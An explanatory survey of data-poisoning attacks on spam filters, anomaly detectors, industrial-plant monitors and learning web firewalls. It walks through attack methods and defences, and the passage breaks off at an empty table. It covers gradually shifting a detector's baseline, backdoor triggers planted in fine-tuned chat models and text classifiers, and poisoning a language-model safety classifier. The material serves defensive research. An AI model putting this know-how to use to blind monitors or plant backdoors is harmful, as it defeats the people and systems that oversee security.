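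The damage also depends on how much the organization relies on the learner. SpamBayes uses only a learner, whereas SpamAssassin combines a similar one with many fixed rules. Nelson and colleagues expected their attacks to work on SpamAssassin's learner too, though perhaps with a different effect.

### Blocking one expected email

A focused attack tries to block one email that the attacker expects the victim to receive. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing competing bids. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rival companies, their products and their employees. The customer marks it as spam, the filter retrains on it, and the rivals' bids go to the spam folder.

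The contractor doesn't need to know exactly what a bid will say, because wrong guesses barely weaken the attack. A word's spam score rises a lot if the attack messages include it but falls very little if they leave it out. For example, suppose the filter learns from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 50 of each. If 101 attack messages omit that word, its score falls only from 0.500 to 0.495.

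The experiments used a 5,000-message inbox and 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. When the attacker could guess 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The paper gives the size of this attack as both 300 messages and 16% of the inbox, but 300 messages would be 6%, and 16% would be 800 messages. In another test, with 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

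The attack did better in a repeat test with a 10,000-message inbox and only targets of more than 100 tokens. An attacker who knew half the words in a target email then succeeded over 90% of the time with 101 messages. Longer emails give the attacker more words to use, so a detailed bid is probably easier to block than a two-line reply.

A focused attack is also harder to notice than a dictionary attack. Its messages can be ordinary in length, so a token limit doesn't stop them. The filter still handles nearly all other mail correctly, and the customer may not know that a bid is missing.

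The same team later tested the opposite attack, which gets spam delivered. The attacker sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, with the same kind of headers that the planned spam will have. If recipients leave these messages in the inbox, the filter learns to associate those headers with legitimate mail. Before the attack, SpamBayes missed about 10% of the attacker's spam. Once attack messages made up 1% of the training data, it missed more than 80%. The attack depends on recipients accepting unsolicited mail from a stranger as legitimate, which they are less certain to do than to recognize junk.

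### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures what each new message would do to the filter before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the mail already collected.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and a second filter on the same 20 plus the new message.
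3. Run both filters on the 50 test messages and compare their errors.
4. Do this five times with different random draws, and average the results.
5. Leave the new message out of training if it causes substantially more errors.

The training sets are tiny, so the effect of a single message is easy to see. One message out of 21 can change many scores, but one out of 10,001 usually changes very few.

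The team tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate test messages that the filter recognized by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those numbers caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. But the gap is not very wide, and 120 messages are too few to show how often RONI would reject honest mail in practice.

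In a larger test by members of the team, RONI still caught every dictionary message, but it also rejected about 3% of honest mail. When there was no attack, using RONI made the filter recognize two or three percentage points less of the legitimate mail but catch 87% of spam instead of 80%. Some honest messages evidently harm the filter more than they help it. RONI may also reject early examples of a new type of spam, which the filter needs, because they look unlike the spam already in the collection. It is also slow, since the original version trains ten small filters for every message it checks.

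RONI worked poorly against focused attacks. In the contractor example, the attack targets a bid that has not arrived yet. If none of the 50 test messages mentions the rival companies, the two filters will probably make the same errors, and RONI will accept the attack message. In the larger test, RONI rejected only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. A defender could add sample bids to the test messages, but would first have to work out which emails somebody might want to block.

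RONI also depends on the mail it samples from. If that mail already contains many attack messages, both filters may learn from them, and adding one more will make little difference.

### Adjusting the thresholds

The team's other defence accepts the attack messages and changes how the filter interprets its scores. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail but tends to raise those of spam too. If spam still scores higher than legitimate mail, new thresholds might separate them again.

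The defender splits the training data in half, trains a filter on one half and uses it to score the other. For any possible threshold $t$, the defender then calculates

$$g(t) = \frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t) + N_{H,>}(t)}$$

where $N_{S,<}(t)$ is the number of spam messages that score below $t$ and $N_{H,>}(t)$ is the number of legitimate messages that score above it. These are the messages on the wrong side of the threshold, and $g(t)$ is the share of them that are spam. The defender sets the lower threshold where $g$ is 0.05, for example where 5 spam messages score below it and 95 legitimate ones above. The upper threshold goes where $g$ is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which makes the "unsure" range narrower.

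In a preliminary test with 10,000 messages, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam during the dictionary attack, and it marked only a moderate amount as "unsure". But it also marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the inbox. Users would no longer lose legitimate mail, but they would have to sort the spam themselves, which helps a spammer almost as much as if they had switched the filter off.

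*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes a later defence that tries to find the attack messages within the spam. The paper distinguishes between retraining a filter and training it for the first time. An organization that retrains may already have a clean model and knows which spam is new. When it trains a filter for the first time, it doesn't know whether the spam contains attack messages, and any that exist are mixed in with the honest spam. The paper presents its method as the first known to succeed in this harder case for naive Bayes filters, which treat words as independent much as SpamBayes does.

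### Neural networks and language models

Newer filters do more than count words, but they still learn from labelled mail. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) opens with a case much like the contractor's, in which a retailer wants a filter to treat a competitor's email as spam. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages but can add to the filter's training data by emailing people at the organization. The paper's experiments used images, so they support the general idea but don't show how well it works on mail.

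Some attacks need many more poisoned examples when the labels are correct. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) considers a spammer who wants any message containing a certain phrase to pass. If the attacker could also choose false labels, fewer than 300 poisoned examples made the attack work every time. With correct labels, a simple version needed close to 3,000, though the paper also describes a version that needs far fewer. SpamBayes was easier to attack because the attacker wanted legitimate mail to be marked as spam, and spam containing the victim's vocabulary directly trains the filter to associate those words with spam. An attacker who wants spam to pass has to supply messages that people will accept as legitimate.

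An attacker may not need to know which language model a filter uses. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), correctly labelled examples prepared with one of three related models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) also worked well against the other two.

Collecting more honest mail may offer less protection than it seems to. In the SpamBayes example, doubling the honest mail to 20,000 messages also doubles the number that contain the rare word, but it lowers the word's final score only from 0.95 to 0.91. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a stronger effect when developers fine-tune chat models: success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. Those attacks trained a chat model to misbehave when its input contained a trigger, and nobody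 has shown that the same rule holds for a mail filter.

Studies of language-model email filters have mostly tested evasion. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained filters based on GPT-2 and BERT, two older models, and then added words typical of legitimate mail to spam. On the Enron emails, the fully trained filters normally missed about 1% of spam. They missed all the spam when the added words came at the start, about a third when the words came after the first sentence, and 3% to 5% when the words came at the end.

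Tang and Li think words at the start of a message influence how the model reads everything after them. The filters read at most 32 tokens of each message, so a simpler explanation may be that words at the start push the actual spam past that limit. A filter that reads whole messages might do much better.

The paper also reports a "data poisoning" test, but Tang and Li planted no messages in it. They trained a filter on one collection of messages and tested it on another. BERT's accuracy fell from 99.7% on the linguistics mailing list it was trained on to 70.4% on the Enron emails. A filter can therefore do much worse on unfamiliar mail, which is a reason to train it on an organization's own messages, including those from strangers.

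Much larger models can classify email without any such training, and an attacker cannot poison them through a company's inbox unless someone trains them on the company's mail. But *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5-72B had persistent trouble distinguishing spam from legitimate mail. Information about links, sender domains and attachments helped them catch phishing but made them pass more spam as legitimate. The boundary is partly a matter of taste, since some people want newsletters that others consider junk. A company that wants a filter to follow its staff's judgement therefore has good reason to fine-tune the model on their labels, which would put outsiders' messages back into the training data.

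None of these experiments planted correctly labelled spam in the training data of a language-model email filter. The closest recent evidence is in *Rapid Poison*, where Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a language-model safety classifier using only examples of the harmful class. By poisoning 1% of its training data, they made it flag up to 100% of chosen harmless inputs.

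## Slowly changing what an anomaly detector treats as normal

Suppose a company's monitoring system records how much each employee downloads from the file server. One employee averages 200 MB a day, and the system raises an alarm when a day's total is more than 100 MB above or below that average. Copying 500 MB of customer records in one day would trigger the alarm. But the system updates the average daily, using a 30-day learning window. Someone with access to the account can therefore download 300 MB on the first day, the most that avoids an alarm, and slightly more each day as the average rises by about 17 MB per working week. After 60 working days the average has reached 400 MB, and a 500 MB download no longer triggers an alarm.

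The person using the account may be a thief with a stolen password, a malicious employee, or an employee who has done nothing wrong. In the last case, an attacker might pose as a client who keeps asking for larger files, or persuade a manager to switch on a tool that copies project folders every night. The employee's downloads then increase for reasons the employee can explain, and anyone who investigates the account will find no intruder. Once the detector treats the larger downloads as normal, the attacker steals the password and takes the customer records.

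In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) call this method boiling frog poisoning, after the folk tale that you can boil a frog by heating its water slowly. Many systems discard flagged activity before they update a baseline, but that does not help here because none of the early downloads triggers an alarm.

### How far an attacker can move the average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much data such an attack takes. Their detector stores the mean of its training examples, called the centroid, and flags anything more than a fixed distance $r$ from it. An example can consist of many measurements, so the accepted region is a ball of radius $r$ around the centroid. The download example has only one measurement, with a centroid of 200 MB and an $r$ of 100 MB.

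In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, the attacker has add-only access. The detector learns from every new example inside the ball and ignores the rest. The ball's radius is fixed, and the first $n$ examples are clean. They also assume that the attacker always knows exactly where the centre is. They consider this realistic because someone who can watch traffic to the same application sees roughly the data that the detector learns from.

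They measure progress as displacement, the distance the centre has moved towards the attacker's goal, in units of the radius:

$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

Here $c_0$ is the original centre, $c_i$ is the centre after $i$ injected examples, and $a$ is an arrow of length one pointing from $c_0$ to the item the attacker wants the detector to accept. The 500 MB download is three radii from the original centre. The detector will accept it once the centre has moved two radii towards it, so the attacker needs $D_i = 2$.

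The attacker's best move is always to place the next example at the very edge of the ball, in the direction of the goal. This shifts the centre by $r$ divided by the number of examples in the mean. If the detector keeps all its data, that number grows with every example, and each one moves the centre less than the one before:

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \leq \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

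The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n$ and $n+i$. Solving for $i$ shows that the attacker needs $i \geq n(e^{D}-1)$ examples, a number that grows exponentially with the distance $D$. If the detector starts with 1,000 examples, the attacker must inject at least about 6,389 more to move it two radii.

A detector with a fixed learning window has to drop something each time it adds an example. In the simplest version it subtracts one average example, so the mean always represents $n$ examples and every injected one moves the centre by the same amount, $r/n$. The displacement is then

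$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

and two radii take only 2,000 injected examples. Dropping a stored example at random gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored example most similar to the new one, which ought to preserve the variety of the data. In simulations the attack still advanced at a steady rate, and when each example had many measurements it advanced faster than against the simplest rule.

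### The effect of honest data

These figures assume that every new example comes from the attacker. On a busy web server, most of the traffic is honest and keeps pulling the centre back. Suppose that the attacker supplies a fraction $\nu$ of new examples, that the honest ones are centred on the original mean, and that the detector learns from all of them. With a fixed window, the expected displacement changes at each step as follows:

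$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{\nu}{n} - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\,E(D_i)$$

The second term is the attacker's push, which is always the same size. The third is the pull of the honest data, which grows as the centre moves away. The two balance when $E(D) = \nu/(1-\nu)$, so an attack that starts from zero approaches this value but never exceeds it. If the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.053 radii, far short of the two radii in the example. To reach two radii, the attacker would have to supply two thirds of the data.

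The next table compares the three cases for a detector with 1,000 initial examples. The last column gives the share at which the limit equals the required shift.

| Shift needed, in radii | Injected examples, all data kept | Injected examples, fixed window | Attacker's share when honest data also arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
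| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

Keeping all the data matters a lot when an attacker needs a large shift, but hardly at all when a small one is enough. The first row is closest to what Kloft and Laskov found in practice. They collected 2,950 ordinary web requests sent to a research institute and used a security testing toolkit to generate 20 kinds of attack on web software. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained. The attacks lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside its boundary, so an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide one.

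In theory, one attack would succeed only if the attacker supplied more than about 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation to check this, the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

Kloft and Laskov point out that such a share of traffic would be hard to generate on a prominent site. It would take very little effort on a quiet one. If an internal service receives 200 legitimate requests a day, an attacker who sends 36 more accounts for over 15% of its traffic.

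The attacker's share of the training data also depends on whose activity the detector averages. A thief who adds to an employee's downloads every day affects every daily total in that employee's personal baseline. In a baseline averaged over fifty employees, the same account supplies 2% of the daily totals, which limits the expected shift to about 0.02 radii. But downloads vary much more across fifty people with different jobs than they do for one person, so the shared baseline may need a much larger radius, and the detector might then miss the theft even without any poisoning.

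### Halting learning when false alarms rise

The limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ assumes that the detector keeps learning from every honest example, however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial. A real detector would start to reject some honest examples on the side of the ball that the centre is moving away from. Each rejection weakens the pull of the honest data and increases the attacker's share of the training data. The centre then moves faster, and more honest examples fall outside the ball.

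These rejections are false positives, so they also warn the defender. Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that stops learning temporarily and returns to a safe earlier state if its false positive rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$. The expected displacement then satisfies

$$E(D_i) \leq \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For an attacker with a 5% share, limiting false positives to 0.5% gives a maximum of about 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 under the artificial assumption. A looser limit of 5% would allow 0.108 radii. In the web experiments, where the normal false positive rate was 0.1%, the researchers judged a 0.5% limit strict enough to protect the detector without disturbing administrators too often.

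The rule only works if the operator can measure the false positive rate reliably. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a confident estimate. Someone also has to determine which alarms are false, but Kloft and Laskov's model assumes this is already known.

The rule will also stop the detector from learning when its baseline most needs updating, such as when a company moves to a new application and the detector flags a lot of harmless traffic. An attacker who can provoke enough false alarms might be able to keep the detector on an outdated baseline.

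### Choosing the length of the learning window

A detector that adapts to change has to accept new behaviour as evidence that normal activity has changed. An attacker can exploit this by poisoning the data gradually. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that a learner cannot tell harmless drift from poisoning, which makes anomaly detection difficult in any environment that keeps changing.

A longer window slows the attack and the detector's adaptation to honest change by the same factor. Suppose honest activity changes permanently, by an amount small enough for the detector to accept. With a window of 1,000 examples and the simplest rule for dropping old data, the centre covers half the distance to the new average after about 693 examples. With a window of 10,000, it takes about 6,930. The number of injected examples the attacker needs to move the centre two radii also rises tenfold, from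 2,000 to 20,000.

A detector that keeps every example resists manipulation better over time, but eventually it hardly adapts at all. Once it has stored a million examples, it needs another million to move halfway to a new average. Kloft and Laskov say this defeats the main purpose of updating the detector continuously.

When the attacker supplies only part of the data, a longer window $n$ slows the attack but does not change its limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$. If the attacker's share is too small, the attack will probably fail even with a fairly short window. A longer window only delays an attacker with a large enough share, though the delay may still be valuable because it gives the defender more time to notice and makes the attacker keep up the extra activity for longer.

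Never retraining the detector is also a poor solution. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of two datasets recorded at different times on the same industrial testbed. The equipment's behaviour had drifted so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data.

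One partial solution is to keep old baselines and compare the current one with them. In the download example, this would show that the average had doubled in three months, even though no single day looked unusual. The comparison would also flag employees who had changed jobs, so somebody would have to find out why each baseline had moved. Asking the employee might not expose an attacker who had caused the change by posing as a client, because the employee's explanation would sound reasonable.

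### Poisoning a backbone network

Rubinstein and colleagues tested both sudden and gradual poisoning on a more complex detector, which looks for floods of traffic crossing an internet backbone. Their data came from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. The network recorded the traffic on each of its links every five minutes.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the main patterns in data with many measurements. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, partly because one flow can cross several links. PCA finds the few directions of joint variation that account for most of the variance, and four were enough for Abilene. The detector treats variation in these directions as normal and measures what remains, called the residual. A flood between two sites raises traffic on an unusual combination of links, which leaves a large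 residual and triggers an alarm.

An attacker can prepare for such a flood by sending junk traffic, or chaff, along the same route during the learning window. To do this, the attacker must control some customers or a router at the site where the route begins. The amount of chaff has to vary, because a constant amount would raise the average without adding variance. If the traffic on that route varies enough, PCA includes the route among its normal directions, and the later flood leaves a much smaller residual.

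In the main experiment, the researchers trained the detector on one week of real traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 routes in each of the test week's 2,016 five-minute intervals. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. The researchers had chosen the two weeks on which it performed best, so this baseline is favourable to the detector.

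One attacker could see the current traffic on one link and added chaff when that link was already busy. This raised the miss rate to 28% when the chaff increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with the same increase. Rubinstein and colleagues included this second attacker only to find the limits of the method, since nobody could have that much information. Adding chaff at random times was less effective than either strategy.

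Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues reported an earlier version of the experiment in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). They found that 4% extra traffic was enough to double the miss rate, and that using more than four principal components did not protect the detector.

An attacker with a 28% chance of success can try again. If attempts succeed independently, at least one of three will get through about 63% of the time, although the failed ones will raise alarms. The defender could not solve the problem by choosing a different alarm threshold, because with 20% extra traffic the detector was close to random guessing at every threshold.

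### Poisoning over several weeks

For the gradual attack, the detector retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding whatever it had flagged. The attacker adds a little chaff at first and more each week. Some of it gets past the current detector and into the next week's training data, so the next detector accepts slightly more chaff. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, suggests that an attacker might use this method to prepare for a known date, such as an election or the Super Bowl.

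When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the miss rate rose from 3.67% to 50% within three weeks. With 15% weekly growth, it passed 70% in the same time. Attacks with 1% or 2% weekly growth also worked but took many more weeks.

The detector's own filtering did little to stop this. At growth rates of up to 5%, it rejected only about 5% of the chaff. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but the rejection rate fell to about the same level after a month of poisoned training. Because the rate fell as the attack succeeded, an operator watching it would have seen what looked like a fading attack.

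A one-week attack needed about 18% extra traffic to reach a 50% miss rate. If each week's 5% increase builds on the last, traffic is about 16% above its original level after three weeks. At this growth rate, the attacker saves little in total volume and benefits mainly because no week looks very different from the one before.

The experiments on gradual poisoning used simulated traffic with no long-term trend. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attack. They argue that the detector's failure on steady data, where it should do well, is strong evidence of a weakness. But the exact percentages may not apply to a real network, where ordinary changes in traffic could hide the poisoning or undo it.

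### A detector based on medians

The team's replacement detector, also called ANTIDOTE, changes how PCA measures variation. Ordinary PCA uses variance, the square of the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate enormously. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}\left(\left|x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)\right|\right)$$

The median of the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 is 12. Their distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the MAD, the median of those distances, is 1. If an attacker changes the last reading to 1,000, the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 442, but the MAD is still 1. An attacker has to control half of the readings to make the MAD arbitrarily large.

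ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which traffic has the largest median absolute deviation. No quick exact solution exists, so it searches a grid of possible directions and repeatedly narrows the search around the best one. It also centres the data on a form of median instead of a mean.

ANTIDOTE also changes how the alarm threshold is calculated. The original formula was based on a normal distribution of residuals, but the real residuals included more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. ANTIDOTE uses a distribution that allows for these values and fits it with the median and the median absolute deviation, so a few very large residuals cannot raise the threshold much.

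On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector. Nelson reports that when the attacker who could see one link added 10% extra traffic, the original became much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE's performance changed only slightly. Rubinstein and colleagues found that ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the contaminated training data.

ANTIDOTE was also more consistent across the network. Nelson found that the original detector was weak on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles even before poisoning, because the directions it treated as normal already covered much of their traffic. ANTIDOTE did not have this weakness, though both detectors were moderately vulnerable on traffic that entered and left the network at Washington.

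ANTIDOTE protects best against a minority of extreme readings. A patient attacker could still move the medians by sending moderate chaff during most intervals, because most of the readings would then be altered. This takes more sustained activity than a few large bursts. A detector that resists unusual readings may also take longer to adapt when legitimate traffic changes.

### Industrial plants

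An attacker on a backbone network can add almost any amount of traffic at any time. Readings from an industrial plant are more constrained because they have to be consistent with the laws of physics. If water flows into a tank faster than it flows out, the level rises, so a falsified level reading can contradict the flow sensor's readings.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested whether this makes such detectors harder to poison. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large error suggests an attack. The detector was retrained periodically on new readings that had not triggered an alarm.

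The attacker controls a sensor and knows everything about the detector. The sensor's false readings go to both the detector and the plant's controller. In one scenario, they show the water level falling by 1 mm every second, so the controller lets in more water and the tank overflows.

Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two programs to generate the poisoned data. The simpler one moves in steps from a normal reading towards the planned attack and retrains the detector after each step. If a step triggers an alarm, the program tries a smaller one. The other program works backwards through the detector's training to calculate which change would help the attack most. In both cases, the poisoned detector also had to avoid raising false alarms on clean data, since these might reveal the attack.

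Kravchik and Shabtai applied the programs to ten attacks recorded at a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. They could not hide any of the attacks at full size, but they could hide four after reducing them to between about a third and 70% of their original size. One of the four needed no poisoning because the smaller version was already below the alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold stopped it. Giving the detector two more related signals prevented poisoning in the other three. They concluded that detectors of this kind cannot easily be manipulated.

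The extended study by Kravchik and colleagues found much less resistance. They simulated seven of the water plant attacks by altering clean recordings, with changes of 83% to 100% of the water-level sensor's normal range. The simpler program hid six of the seven in every test, but hid the seventh, the slowly falling water level, only when the detector examined two readings at a time. The more elaborate program hid between four and six, depending on how many readings the detector examined at a time.

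In two of the successful attacks, the detector used the same four signals that had prevented poisoning in the earlier study. Adding related sensors is therefore not a dependable defence, even if it sometimes helps. The two studies prepared their attack data differently and used detectors that differed in some details, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

Poisoning generally took more effort when the detector used longer sequences. For one attack, the simpler program needed a single poisoning sample against a detector that used two readings at a time, but 32 against one that used 30. In tests on artificial signals, the researchers could make the detector accept almost any attack given unlimited time, but many attacks needed several times as much poisoning data as original training data. In a real plant, ordinary drift might undo the attacker's work before it was finished, or an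 operator might notice the false readings.

Recorded data also cannot show how a plant would respond to poisoning. Kravchik and colleagues therefore tested the simpler program on a simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, in which the controllers react to sensor readings. They found this kind of system hard to poison. A false reading can make a controller adjust the process, and the adjustment may make the poison easier to detect or the final attack less effective.

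## Attackers already present when learning begins

Gradual poisoning starts from a clean baseline, but a newly installed detector may never have one, which is called the cold-start problem. The detector learns from live traffic, and an attacker may already be active when it starts learning.

Fortinet's *Step 6*, a page from an older setup guide for a product that detects floods of traffic, calls for about 2 to 7 days of "attack-free learning". But an operator would already need a working detector to confirm that a week of traffic was free of attacks, because a busy site receives far more traffic than people can read. A longer learning window gives a fuller picture of normal activity, but also gives attacks more time to get into the data.

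*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) shows how much damage attacks in the training data can do. The team recorded 500 hours of real traffic to three servers, including attacks on forum software. They trained Anagram, a detector that looks for unfamiliar sequences of bytes, without first removing the attacks. Anagram then flagged none of the 250 attack packets in the 100 hours kept for testing, because it had learned to treat those kinds of attack as normal. Making it more sensitive would have produced more false alarms without catching the attacks.

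### Letting time slices vote

Cretu and colleagues wanted to clean the training data without a verified clean sample to compare it with. They assumed that any particular attack usually occupies only a small part of a long recording. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the first 300 hours of traffic into 100 slices of three hours, and train a separate small model on each slice.
2. Run all 100 models on every packet from the next 100 hours.
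3. Discard each packet that too many of the models flag.
4. Train the final detector on the packets that remain.

The score of a packet $P$ is the weighted share of models that flag it:

$$\text{score}(P) = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(P)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $L_i(P)$ is 1 if model $i$ flags the packet and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the model's weight, which can be equal for all models or set to the number of packets in each model's slice. The method discards a packet if its score is above a threshold $V$. An attack that lasts six hours affects at most three slices, so the other 97 models should still flag it. With equal weights, its packets then score at least 0.97 and are discarded at any sensible threshold.

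After this cleaning, Anagram flagged every attack packet on all three servers. Cleaning also improved a second detector, Payl, on each server, but it couldn't make up for that detector's weaknesses. Payl still missed between 13% and 39% of the attacks, partly because some of them resembled the site's ordinary traffic.

False alarms increased too. On one server, Anagram's false positive rate rose from 0.01% to 0.34%. That is about 2,200 false alarms among 656,000 packets, compared with 70 real attack packets. Some of the increase occurred because the method can't distinguish a short attack from a rare but legitimate event. A monthly payroll job, for example, would probably be discarded. The team proposed sending flagged packets to a closely monitored copy of the server to check automatically whether they did any harm.

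The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the best results. That is easier when you know where the attacks are, which someone installing a new detector doesn't. The team later worked on this problem in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, which aims to calibrate such detectors without a human operator.

### When an attack outlasts the slices

The method fails if the attack appears in enough slices. With 100 equally weighted models and a threshold of 0.35, an attack packet stays in the training data if at least 65 models accept it. If one copy is enough to make a model accept the attack, the attacker needs only 65 packets over 300 hours, plus some in the traffic used to train the final detector. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises the requirement to 85 slices, but the method then discards more unusual legitimate traffic.

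Cretu and colleagues tested this by putting one type of attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final model. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server. Its false positive rate stayed the same or fell slightly, so an operator would have had no warning.

The attacker does have to repeat much the same content. In another test, the team put 20 different disguised versions of a piece of attack code into each of the 100 slices. All 100 models still flagged the new versions in the next batch of traffic. Varying an attack can help it avoid matching a known signature, but here it kept the models from becoming familiar with the attack.

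One proposed remedy for long-running attacks is to have several sites share models of the traffic they discarded. If an attacker has spent two weeks poisoning one site, another site may have received the same attack only briefly and discarded it. The poisoned site can then remove anything that matches the other site's model. In tests where one of the three servers was poisoned, this restored detection to 100%. The quick version took less than half a minute but roughly doubled or tripled false alarms, because traffic that is abnormal on one site can be normal on another. Rechecking every training packet avoided that increase and took between 11 and 33 minutes.

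Sharing fails if the attacker poisons every participating site. Sharing also gives each site some control over the others' training data. A dishonest site could list legitimate traffic as abnormal, and the others would start to block it. Cretu and colleagues left that problem for later work.

### A firewall that learns what to allow

*WAPP*, published in September 2026, studies the cold-start problem in web firewalls. Most web firewalls rely on signatures, which describe known attacks. WAPP, short for Whitelisting Autonomous Policy Producer, instead learns what each field on a website normally contains and blocks everything else. If a page-number field has only received digits, WAPP can block any request that puts a quotation mark or a slash there, even if nobody has written a signature for that attack. But if attacks are already arriving when WAPP starts learning, it may add their characters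 to its list of allowed input.

The system works in stages:

1. **Collection.** WAPP records live requests and the server's responses.
2. **Trust filtering.** It applies up to seven tests, called trust signals, to limit the influence of suspicious requests.
3. **Rule writing.** A statistical program writes a rule for each address on the site, covering which fields a request may contain and what type, range and characters each field allows.
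4. **Scoring.** Each rule gets a score from 0 to 1, based mainly on how many requests support it, from how many network addresses and over how many hours.
5. **Replay before enforcement.** WAPP loads the rule into the firewall without letting it block real users, then replays legitimate requests and known attacks that were not in the training data.

An operator can then enforce the rules that pass, and the system keeps monitoring them. The researchers also had a language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, write rules. Its rules blocked fewer legitimate requests than the statistical program's but showed no clear advantage in stopping attacks.

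To measure poisoning, the study combines two quantities. Let $E$ be the share of test attacks that the learned rules admit, and $C$ the share of rules that admit at least one attack. The failure score is their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2EC}{E + C}$$

If both are zero, $F$ is zero. The study calls a system "resilient" if $F$ is at most 0.10, "degraded" if above 0.10 and up to 0.40, and "broken" if above 0.40. It also reports resilience as $1-F$.

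These labels are strict when a test covers only one field, because there is then only one rule and a single attack that gets through makes $C$ equal 1. If one or two of ten test attacks get through, the field is labeled degraded, and if three do, it is labeled broken.

### A handful of requests

The clearest results come from the username field of the Damn Vulnerable Web Application, a deliberately insecure practice site. The researchers trained the rule on 990 legitimate requests plus some malicious ones, with the trust filter switched off. They assumed the malicious requests had already passed a signature firewall, since a blocked request would not be used for learning. This assumption is reasonable because, in a separate test, five of eleven disguised attacks got past the OWASP Core Rule Set, a common set of signatures, at its recommended setting.

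| Poisoning rate | Malicious requests, approximately | Test attacks admitted | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | Resilient |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% | Degraded |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% | Broken |
| 1% to 10% | 10 to 110 | 100% | Broken |

The figures for 0.2% and 0.5% are averages of three runs, each with ten test attacks. With the filter off, the rule allows a character no matter how small a share of requests contain it, so the same five requests might do similar damage on a site with a hundred times as much legitimate traffic, where the poisoning rate would be 0.005%.

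The poisoned rule still accepted all 15 legitimate usernames in the test, so no user would have complained. Poisoning an allowlist makes it more permissive, which an operator who watches only for false alarms won't notice.

On another test site, the rule for a free-text comment field admitted three of the ten attacks even before any poisoning, because ordinary comments contain many of the same punctuation marks as attacks. No amount of clean training data would fix this, at least for rules that mainly restrict characters.

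### Which trust signals helped

The researchers tested the seven trust signals on a synthetic dataset of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests to an application they had built. Without filtering, eight of the eleven learned rules let through at least one attack, and resilience was 53%. Filtering with all seven signals raised resilience to 90%. A 2003 method by Christopher Kruegel and Giovanni Vigna, which profiles properties of each field such as length and character distribution, reached 62%.

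The next table shows how well each signal worked alone, and what an attacker would have to do to satisfy it.

| Trust signal | Resilience with this signal alone | How an attacker could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
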